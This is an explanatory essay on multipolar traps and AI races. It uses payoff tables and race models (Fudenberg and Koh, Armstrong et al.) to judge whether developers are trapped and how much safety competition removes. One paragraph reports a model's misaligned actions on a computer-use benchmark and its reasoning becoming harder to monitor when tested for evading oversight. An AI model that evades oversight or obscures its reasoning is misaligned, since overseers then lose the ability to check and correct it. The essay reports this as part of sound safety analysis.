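# Multipolar traps and races to the bottom in AI safety: how to judge whether they hold and whether they end

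## What a multipolar trap is and what has to be judged

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competitors each sacrifice something they all value, because any that refuses loses ground to the others. People who work on AI safety use the idea to explain why companies that say they fear their own products might still build them faster than they would like. The companies would be sacrificing safety work, or human oversight of what their systems do.

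Suppose two developers have each finished training a new model, and the managers of both companies would like to spend another three months testing before release. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, some of its customers try the rival's newer model during those months and stay with it. As long as those customers matter more to each company than the problems its own testing would catch, each does better by releasing immediately, whether or not the other waits. So both release early and end up with roughly the market shares they would have had if both had waited.

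The three months and the revenue lost with them are the *safety tax*, the speed, money or performance a developer gives up by being careful. The outcome in which both release early is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. Even a manager who fully understands the problem cannot fix it from inside one company. If the same thing happens with every new model, so that three months of testing shrinks to two and then to one, the companies are in a *race to the bottom*, in which competition lowers a standard round after round.

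Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. (An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so anyone with the hardware can run or change it.) Mozilla promotes open-source software and has some interest in the gap looking small. But if the estimate is near the truth, two American companies that agreed to wait three months would lose most of their lead over rivals who hadn't agreed to wait.

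### From the commons to Moloch

The best-known early version of the idea is in Hardin (1968), *The Tragedy of the Commons*, which uses the example of a cattle pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so he and his neighbours keep adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin also pointed out that such an arrangement can work tolerably for centuries, because war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can support. The pasture is ruined only when life becomes more stable, so a trap can go unnoticed for a long time while some unrelated limit holds it in check.

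Alexander (2014) turned the idea of a multipolar trap into a general theory of what goes wrong in societies in *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. He took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and gave it to the force that seems to drive these traps. He does not believe the force exists, but uses the name to talk about outcomes that nobody chose and everybody dislikes.

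*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog Nintil, repeats one of his numerical examples. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's waste. If every farm uses a filter, each earns $700. But an owner who disconnects his filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others drop to $699. The others copy him, and every farm earns nothing again. An owner who then reinstalls a filter alone pays $300 a month to recover $1, even though his filter is worth $1,000 a month to all the farms combined.

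Alexander's central claim is that multipolar traps arise wherever people compete to maximise one thing. Eventually they can sacrifice some other value to get more of that thing. Those who do so prosper, and those who refuse fall behind or disappear. Once everyone left has made the trade, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost the value. The process then repeats until, in the limit, competitors keep only what helps them win. He imagines rats on a crowded island, where a sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food slowly replaces the rats who paint.

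The world has not reached that point, and Alexander offers four reasons. One is spare resources, as when a whale carcass sinks to the sea floor and the first animals to find it live easily for a while. Another is physical limits, since a slaveholder who starves his workers gets less work out of them. The third is that competitors often win by giving people what they want, so a coffee plantation cannot let its coffee get too bad or its wages too low. The last is coordination, meaning agreements plus some way of enforcing them. He expects technology to weaken the first three, because minds that can copy themselves would soon use up any surplus, machines need no sleep, and an owner with robots has no workers to keep happy. He doubts that coordination will improve fast enough to compensate.

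Alexander's solution is a single "gardener" over everything, a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is far enough ahead to suppress all competition permanently. He thinks one country walling itself off to protect its values would not be enough, because it would still face foreign armies and companies. His gardener is close to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the highest level of the world order. It would probably also mean *lock-in*, a state of the world in which some institution or set of values stays in place for a very long time. Alexander's essay mostly assumes that a single winner would end the competition, but that needs to be tested.

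The Nintil reply argues that Alexander's pessimism assumes nearly perfect competition among perfectly selfish people, and that relaxing either assumption a little changes the result. Alexander's most extreme example is a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who refuses or complains. Nintil answers that someone would say at a family dinner that the rule is mad, the family would agree and not kill him, and the news would spread between households until nobody enforced the rule. More generally, people mostly deal with each other repeatedly, and cooperation can then be an equilibrium too. Field evidence also supports the reply. The economist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in 2009 for work that included, according to Wikipedia's article *Tragedy of the commons*, examples of local communities that managed shared resources without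 rules from above.

These are good objections to the claim that traps are always inescapable, but they apply only in part to AI. Ostrom's communities could regulate who used the resource, and family members can see what the others are doing. AI developers cannot decide who enters their industry, and they see little of each other's unreleased work. If one of them could gain a decisive lead, there might be no later round in which to punish it for cheating.

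### Telling a trap from its lookalikes

By the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading companies were describing their position in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute. He called for *pacing*, which means deliberately advancing AI capabilities more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, but no company visibly slowed down. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei of 16 models launched in September by ten Chinese companies, and puts the number launched by the big American developers that month at 10 to 12 or more. Industry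 insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

All this is what a trap would look like from outside. It is also what several other things would look like.

A reckless developer would skip the three months of testing even if it had no rivals. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, quit in September 2026, he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). His charge could describe either recklessness or a trap. If a developer could be certain that its rivals were waiting, it would wait too if it was trapped, but would use the opening if it was reckless. Nintil makes the same point about sweatshops, whose owners may run dangerous buildings because they do not care about the workers,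 in which case there is no coordination problem to solve.

A trapped company should welcome a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once, because it could then be careful without losing ground, whereas a reckless company should oppose one. But a company's public support for a rule is weaker evidence that it is trapped than it looks, because a rule that slows everybody also benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that there is a race to the bottom but observes that Anthropic was winning it at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, interviewed by Tom's Hardware, thought many of the safety worries were genuine but that commercial considerations also mattered a great deal as cheaper rivals caught up. The same support from a developer that was behind would be stronger evidence.

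Honest disagreement about the danger is harder to distinguish from a trap. A developer who believes that three more months of testing would find nothing sees no loss in releasing early. It needs better evidence about the risk, and would consider a common rule pointless. Some experimental evidence suggests that disagreement is not the only cause of unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone would not produce that pattern. This was a laboratory game, though, and in real companies disagreement and competitive pressure can reinforce each other, since a manager who is behind has a strong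 motive to conclude that the testing was unnecessary.

Competition can also make products safer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, treats competitive pressure as a real concern but notes that it does not always reduce safety, because legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Amodei says Anthropic has tried from the beginning to start a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. This works where buyers can see how safe a product is and want that safety for themselves. In Alexander's example, by contrast, a coffee plantation stops serving its customers' interests once it finds a pesticide that raises the yield but makes customers ill without their knowing why.

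An AI model can have some safety properties that buyers notice and others that they don't. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, the share of misaligned outcomes on a computer-use benchmark was 3.4%, against 18.8% for an earlier model, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor when it tested the model's ability to evade oversight. Customers will notice if their software agent stops overstepping its instructions, but hardly any will notice that the developer's staff now find it harder to check what the model is doing. These results don't show that competition caused either change. They do show why the claim that "the market wants safe AI" is less reassuring than it seems, and that claim doesn't address harms to people who never bought the product.

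### One race or many

Suppose the developers are in a trap. It still makes a great difference how long the trap lasts.

The *transition* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A *one-off race* is a competition whose danger ends with the transition, perhaps because one developer has won permanently or because building AI carefully by then takes no more resources than building it carelessly. A *recurring race* starts again afterwards. Much of the case for pacing implicitly assumes a one-off race. Amodei argued, in a passage The Indian Express quotes, that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. That delay has to be secured only once if there is a single such threshold, but if the race restarts, somebody has to secure another, perhaps from competitors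 who were not party to the first deal.

A race can restart when new competitors enter it. *Diffusion*, the spread of a capability from the first developer to others, brings in companies and governments that never agreed to any earlier restraint, and open-weight models speed it up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei already writes of a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Some of them will be abroad, which limits what any one government can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concedes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but says this is hard beyond the borders of a sovereign state.

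New technologies can also restart it, with the same competitors as before. Alexander's examples are steam engines, which first let people get ahead by polluting the air, and nuclear weapons, which gave countries an arms race they could not have had earlier. The third source is a new *margin of advantage*, meaning anything on which one competitor can get ahead of another, such as training speed, price, or how much an AI may do without approval. Two companies that agree to test for three months and keep to it can still compete by letting their models spend money or change software with nobody checking.

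*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a theoretical model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a rising safety threshold while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low, but not when it is high. Even a low risk adds up over many rounds. For example, a hypothetical 1% chance of catastrophe in each round comes to about 40% over fifty rounds. The model has only two firms, and both share the disaster, so it does not cover a newcomer who thinks the risk is imaginary.

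The *time of perils* hypothesis is that *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If a race keeps restarting, the risk may not stay low, and getting safely through the next few years would then protect much less of the future than the hypothesis implies.

The first question is whether AI developers are in a trap at all, which depends on what each of them gains and loses by waiting. The second is how large the loss is, since losing a week of testing is much less serious than losing most of it. Models can give estimates of the loss, and experiments and the companies' own record can check them. The third question is how long the trap would last, which depends on how quickly new competitors catch up, whether competition shifts to new technologies and ways of competing,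 and whether carelessness would still be an advantage once the transition is over. The two main hopes for an ending, a single winner and a lasting agreement, have to be judged against those answers. The value of reducing existential risk comes last because it depends on all the rest.

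## How to tell which game the developers are playing

People who say that AI companies are racing can mean several situations, which differ in what would slow the companies down. In some, the companies need a rule with penalties, while in others it would be enough for each company to be sure that the rest were slowing down too. A small table of payoffs distinguishes the cases.

### One table with different risks

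Suppose two labs each choose whether to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each gets 5. If only one is fast, it gets 8 and the careful one gets 1. If both are fast, each gets 4. A lab that expects its rival to be careful chooses to be fast, because 8 is more than 5. A lab that expects its rival to be fast also chooses to be fast, because 4 is more than 1. Both end up with 4 when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

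The game can also include a catastrophe that reduces both labs' payoffs to zero, with probability p₁ if one lab is fast and p₂ if both are. Each lab's expected payoff is then its original payoff times the probability of no catastrophe.

With p₁ at 20% and p₂ at 40%, a lab that is fast alone expects 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and its careful rival expects 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Two fast labs expect 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 each. Even with a 20% chance of ruin from its own haste, each lab still does better by being fast, whether its rival is careful (6.4 rather than 5) or fast (2.4 rather than 0.8). The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a worse one, because the labs end up with less than half of what each would get if both were careful.

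With p₁ at 40% and p₂ at 60%, being fast alone is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, being careful alone 0.6, and being fast together 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. A lab that is sure its rival is careful now does better by being careful too (5 rather than 4.8), while a lab that is sure its rival is fast does better by being fast (1.6 rather than 0.6). All-careful and all-fast are therefore both equilibria. This is a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to go after a rabbit alone.

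The outcome of a stag hunt depends on how much each lab trusts the other to be careful. If a lab puts the chance that its rival will be careful at q, Careful is worth 5q + 0.6(1 − q) and Fast is worth 4.8q + 1.6(1 − q). Careful is worth more only if q is above five sixths, or about 83%. Two labs that both want the careful outcome will therefore race if each is only 80% confident that the other will be careful.

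If p₁ stays at 40% and p₂ rises above 85%, each lab's expected payoff when both are fast is less than 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, which is what a lab can expect if it is careful while its rival is fast. Being careful is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both labs to be careful.

| Chance of catastrophe if one lab is fast / if both are | Both careful | Fast alone | Careful alone | Both fast | Equilibrium |
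|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 | Both fast |
| 20% / 40% | 5 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Both fast |
| 40% / 60% | 5 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | Both careful, or both fast |
| 40% / 90% | 5 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Both careful |
| 20% / 90% | 5 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | One fast, one careful |

The bottom row is a game of *chicken*, in which each lab wants to be the only fast one. Confidence that the other lab will be careful makes things worse in this game because it gives a lab a reason to speed up.

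Which game a lab is in depends on what it would do if it were certain that its rival was careful, and what it would do if it were certain that its rival was fast. In the table, Fast is the better reply to a careful rival when 8(1 − p₁) is more than 5, which means p₁ is below 37.5%. Against a fast rival, the better reply depends on how much danger the second fast lab adds. If it adds none, so that p₁ and p₂ are equal, Fast is the best reply however high the risk.

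In the 20%/40% game, the remedy has to change the payoffs. A penalty on Fast worth more than 1.4 makes Careful the best reply to a careful rival, and one worth more than 1.6 makes Careful the best reply whatever the rival does. In the 40%/60% game, no penalty is strictly necessary, but each lab needs good evidence about the other.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, each corresponding to a number used here. The conditions are that companies trust each other (a high q), gain a lot from mutual care (the 5), lose little by being careful alone (the 1), gain little by being fast alone (the 8) and do badly if everyone is fast (the 4). They add that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. They also argue that drug companies,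 which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for most of their failures.

### Racing and pacing when speed can change

In the table, each lab makes one decision at fixed odds. In the two-firm model mentioned earlier, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can change speed at any moment, and the danger depends on how far safety work has progressed.

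A firm's speed lies between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The *capability frontier* is the leading firm's capability. A *safety threshold*, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. While the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard*, the rate at which disaster occurs, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

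Under the racing strategy, firms always move at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are. If they are level with each other and at the threshold, they advance with it at speed g. If they are level but somewhat above it, they pause until it catches up. If they are too far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best moment, if there is one, to stop and wait for it.

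Which strategy is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual one. There are three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing from the threshold is not.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

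The lower boundary is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. The upper boundary is the extra growth a firm gets by racing while its rival's course stays the same. When the hazard exceeds the upper boundary, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

The boundaries are 0.5 and 1 when α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between these boundaries, with an effective hazard of 0.9. If the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing from the start. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms in a race that neither prefers.

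In the low-hazard region, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are not trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Any loss falls on people outside the firms, and a rule that slowed both firms would make both worse off. When the firms can see each other's progress immediately, the model has no prisoner's dilemma between pacing and racing at all. Firms that start level at the threshold can then sustain pacing whenever both prefer it.

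Faster safety progress favours pacing, because racing then gains less ground. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.3 and g is 0.5, the hazard is below the lower boundary, so the firms race. If g rose to 0.9, the boundaries would drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard would rule out the racing strategy. Safety research alone may not be enough, though, because if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Patience also favours pacing in that case, since patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race. If the hazard is constant, patience doesn't change the boundaries.

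The prisoner's dilemma comes back when labs can hide the models they have built. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that abandons pacing runs at full speed until the lag ends, and by the time its rival reacts, it has a lead it can keep. In the middle region, provided the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than a critical length. With the same α, β and g and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives a critical lag of about 0.61 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6. If the lag is longer than the critical length, both firms still prefer pacing, but neither can stick to it without risking falling behind. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, follow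 research inside the companies.

Better monitoring does not always help. In an earlier model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) made stopping irreversible and let each firm suspect that its rival might be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when each firm would stop if the other did. If trust is middling, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then do harm, because a firm that expects to learn soon whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see before it stops too.

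### The objection that this is not a prisoner's dilemma

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has long argued that the usual picture of an AI arms race is mistaken. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) starts with an ordinary arms race, in which a side loses 1 by building weapons and the better-armed side takes 10 from the other. She then supposes that any building has a 50% chance of destroying everything. If neither side builds, both get 0. If one side builds alone, it expects −1 and the other gets −10. If both build, each expects −6. Each side should therefore do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt.

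She also gives an example in which AI is fairly safe, with a 7% chance of doom, and the opponent puts everything into speed. The best response is still to put everything into safety, because she assumes that half of one side's safety work also protects the other. The result depends heavily on that assumption and would not hold if the rival ignored the research.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the chance of doom at which one game turns into the other. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma ends at 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, it ends at 1%. This boundary depends only on what a side would do if the other had already paused, so how bad it would be to lose the race has no effect on it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about states and calls their situation a trust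 dilemma. It assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. A report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND gives the opposite diagnosis in its title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

A second part of the objection is that talk of a race helps to create one. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) points out that people can race hard in a situation that doesn't reward it. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing what is inside. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. Askell and colleagues warn that needlessly adversarial rhetoric may become self-fulfilling. In the 40%/60% game,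 for example, if such talk lowers each lab's confidence in the other from 85% to 80%, both switch from Careful to Fast, although no payoff has changed.

There is some evidence of this between the United States and China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology companies have used the threat of a Chinese lead to argue against regulation and for government contracts, while China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention human-level general AI. The heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build it, but their companies invest far less than their American rivals. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the US government's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is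 a single anecdote, and it doesn't show how large the effect is.

### What the labs believe and what they stand to lose

The objection is logically sound, but it doesn't establish which game the labs are playing. Their managers act on the risk they perceive and on the share of the loss they would bear.

If the true risks are 40% and 60% but both labs believe they are 20% and 40%, the labs will behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances about the other lab will not slow them down. Even if only one lab is sceptical, it will be fast whatever the other does. A worried rival that knows this does better by being fast too, because its expected payoff is then 1.6 rather than 0.6.

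Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Ten per cent is far below the 37.5% at which the game in the table becomes a stag hunt. But the table counts a catastrophe only as a loss of earnings, with a payoff of zero. If managers counted it as −22, the boundary would fall to exactly 10%. So if the head of a lab believes the risk is 10%, whether the lab is in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much he thinks he would lose in a catastrophe.

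A company may lose much less than the public in a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe destroys only half of each lab's payoff and the rest of the damage falls on others. If the risk is 40% when one lab is fast and 60% when both are, being fast alone is worth 6.4, being careful alone 0.8 and being fast together 2.8. The stag hunt is then a prisoner's dilemma again. Askell and colleagues note that a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it may give too little weight to the worst outcomes. In Time magazine in 2023, Grace herself wrote that it might not matter much to most people whether Meta beat Microsoft, but that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care much more. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the managers too, and Fudenberg and Koh say that pacing would be easier to support if firms took any of society's losses into account.

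An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. Suppose a lab in the 40%/60% game counts losing as −10 instead of 1. It still prefers to be careful if its rival is, so the game is still a stag hunt, but it now needs to be 97% sure that its rival will be careful, instead of 83%, before it will be careful itself. In the 40%/90% game, the same change brings back the equilibrium in which everyone is fast, because being careful alone is now worth −6 and being fast together is worth 0.4. So the LessWrong post is right that the fear of losing does not create a prisoner's dilemma, but the Lowy article may still be right that states would race.

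Lab heads' statements are some evidence of their preferences. Fudenberg and Koh relate that an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. He answered, "I think so." In a prisoner's dilemma, a player would want to go fast even if the others paused, so his answer points to a stag hunt. Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but that is less informative, because players in both games prefer mutual care to mutual speed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, is also less informative. It says that each company is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, which could be true in either game.

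Developers also give up little by making such statements. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* quotes the analyst Carolina Milanesi, who thinks that investors in Anthropic's planned share sale are paying partly for its reputation for safety, and that Amodei's essay on pacing adds to that reputation.

### How a misdiagnosis shows

If people mistake a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt, they will work on building trust, which will not help. The labs will exchange assurances and perhaps let inspectors in, and then one of them will speed up once it is sure that the others have slowed down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. The lack of any visible slowdown since then does not prove that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each lab would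 slow down only if it were confident enough that the others would too, and the endorsements may not have given any lab that confidence.

We would learn more from inspection. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, without waiting for others, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. We would expect such reciprocity in a stag hunt, but letting evaluators in hurts a company much less than falling behind does. If the evaluators confirm that one lab has slowed down and its rivals still carry on at full speed, a lack of trust was not the obstacle, and only a common rule with penalties is likely to work.

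The opposite mistake is to treat a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma. Governments then conclude that only an enforceable treaty would help, and if they think one is impossible, they tell their companies to hurry. Each side sees the other hurrying, as it expected, so this mistake is harder to notice. It would become apparent if a lab or government slowed down soon after getting reliable evidence that its rival had done so, without being threatened with a penalty.

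People can also mistake a situation for a trap when the labs simply think the risk is low or expect others to bear the loss. Such labs oppose a common rule, and they are more likely to change course after an accident or a change in liability law than after a promise from a competitor. A lab that cancels a training run because of a bad test result, without first checking what its rivals are doing, is in the 40%/90% game, and better tests would help it more than a treaty would.

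## How to estimate how much safety competition removes

The safety that labs lose to competition is the difference between how careful they are when they compete and how careful they would be under a common rule. Knowing that labs are in a prisoner's dilemma is not enough to tell how large this difference is. Nobody can observe how careful competing labs would be under a common rule, so anyone who wants a number has to use a model and supply its inputs.

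### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early, very simple model in which several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

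A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely and 0 after a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e, or *enmity*, is how much the team minds a rival's safe success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the lead. It then wins, and it gets roughly s − lead. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works safely with probability s, so the rival gets (1 − e)s. The rival is indifferent between the two when

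s − lead = (1 − e)s, which means s = lead / e.

The leader chooses a safety level of lead / e, because the rival would overtake it if it were any more careful. If its lead is larger than e, it chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The rival would then get 0.3 by overtaking and the same by staying behind (0.5 × 0.6). If the leader raised safety to 0.7, the rival would get 0.4 by overtaking but only 0.35 by staying behind. A leader with no rivals would choose complete safety, so in this model competition causes all the risk.

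The formula measures the lead in the same units as safety. If complete precautions would delay a release by ten months, a three-month lead counts as 0.3. Enmity is harder to estimate because it differs between a company's shareholders, who may lose most of their investment if a rival wins, and its staff, who would benefit from a rival's safe AI like everyone else.

The formula also assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose instead that complete carelessness carries only a 20% risk and that precautions reduce it in proportion. With e = 0.5 and the leader at a safety level of 0.6, the rival would get 0.86 by overtaking with a safety level of 0.3, and only 0.46 by staying behind. It would therefore overtake, so the leader has to keep its safety level down to 0.3, the size of its lead, unless the teams hardly mind losing. The chance of disaster falls from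 40% to 14%, but the leader takes only half as many precautions.

### More teams and more information

For races with more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners. They then compare three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

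| Teams | µ | e | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all of these cases, but not when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take large risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

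More surprisingly, the risk is lowest throughout when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. When teams know everybody's capability, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader has almost no lead to give up for safety. When each team knows only its own, the danger comes from weak teams, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. Public knowledge of capability is therefore usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but not when both µ and e are low, as in the bottom row.

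These results assume that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A parameter called *decisiveness* sets how much a given advantage improves a state's odds of winning. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins about 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, and about 95% of the time at 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches lead / e again.

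Luck generally makes the race safer, because a state that cuts corners can no longer be confident of winning by it. Luck also makes public knowledge of capabilities safer than private knowledge, except when decisiveness is high. In a case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer at a decisiveness of 6. If the loser's work can cause a disaster too, the risk goes up, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This is probably closer to the position of AI companies, since several of them run powerful models at the same time.

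Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases, including the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The Americans could not check, assumed they were behind, and built quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked their cases to illustrate the model, so these cases are weak evidence that it is right.

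This is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The results differ because firms in their model can react to each other, while each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses only once and can use information only to judge how close the race is.

### Putting months and percentages on the loss

In November 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers a *takeoff period*, which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. When they race, they put half into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers.

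In the model, danger comes from having a powerful AI system in use, which adds danger every month, and from training a stronger one, which adds danger with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both. In the baseline, a year of safety research lowers the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each stage knowing more about safety, but it also spends longer there.

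Gan calls the net effect the *value of a month*, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant, so a 75% probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39. Labs slow down until the value of a month falls to their *hurdle*, the smallest reduction in hazard for which they would accept a month's delay.

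The hurdle is low under a common rule because all the labs arrive later together and none loses ground. Waiting only delays their profits, which Gan discounts at 0.25% a month.

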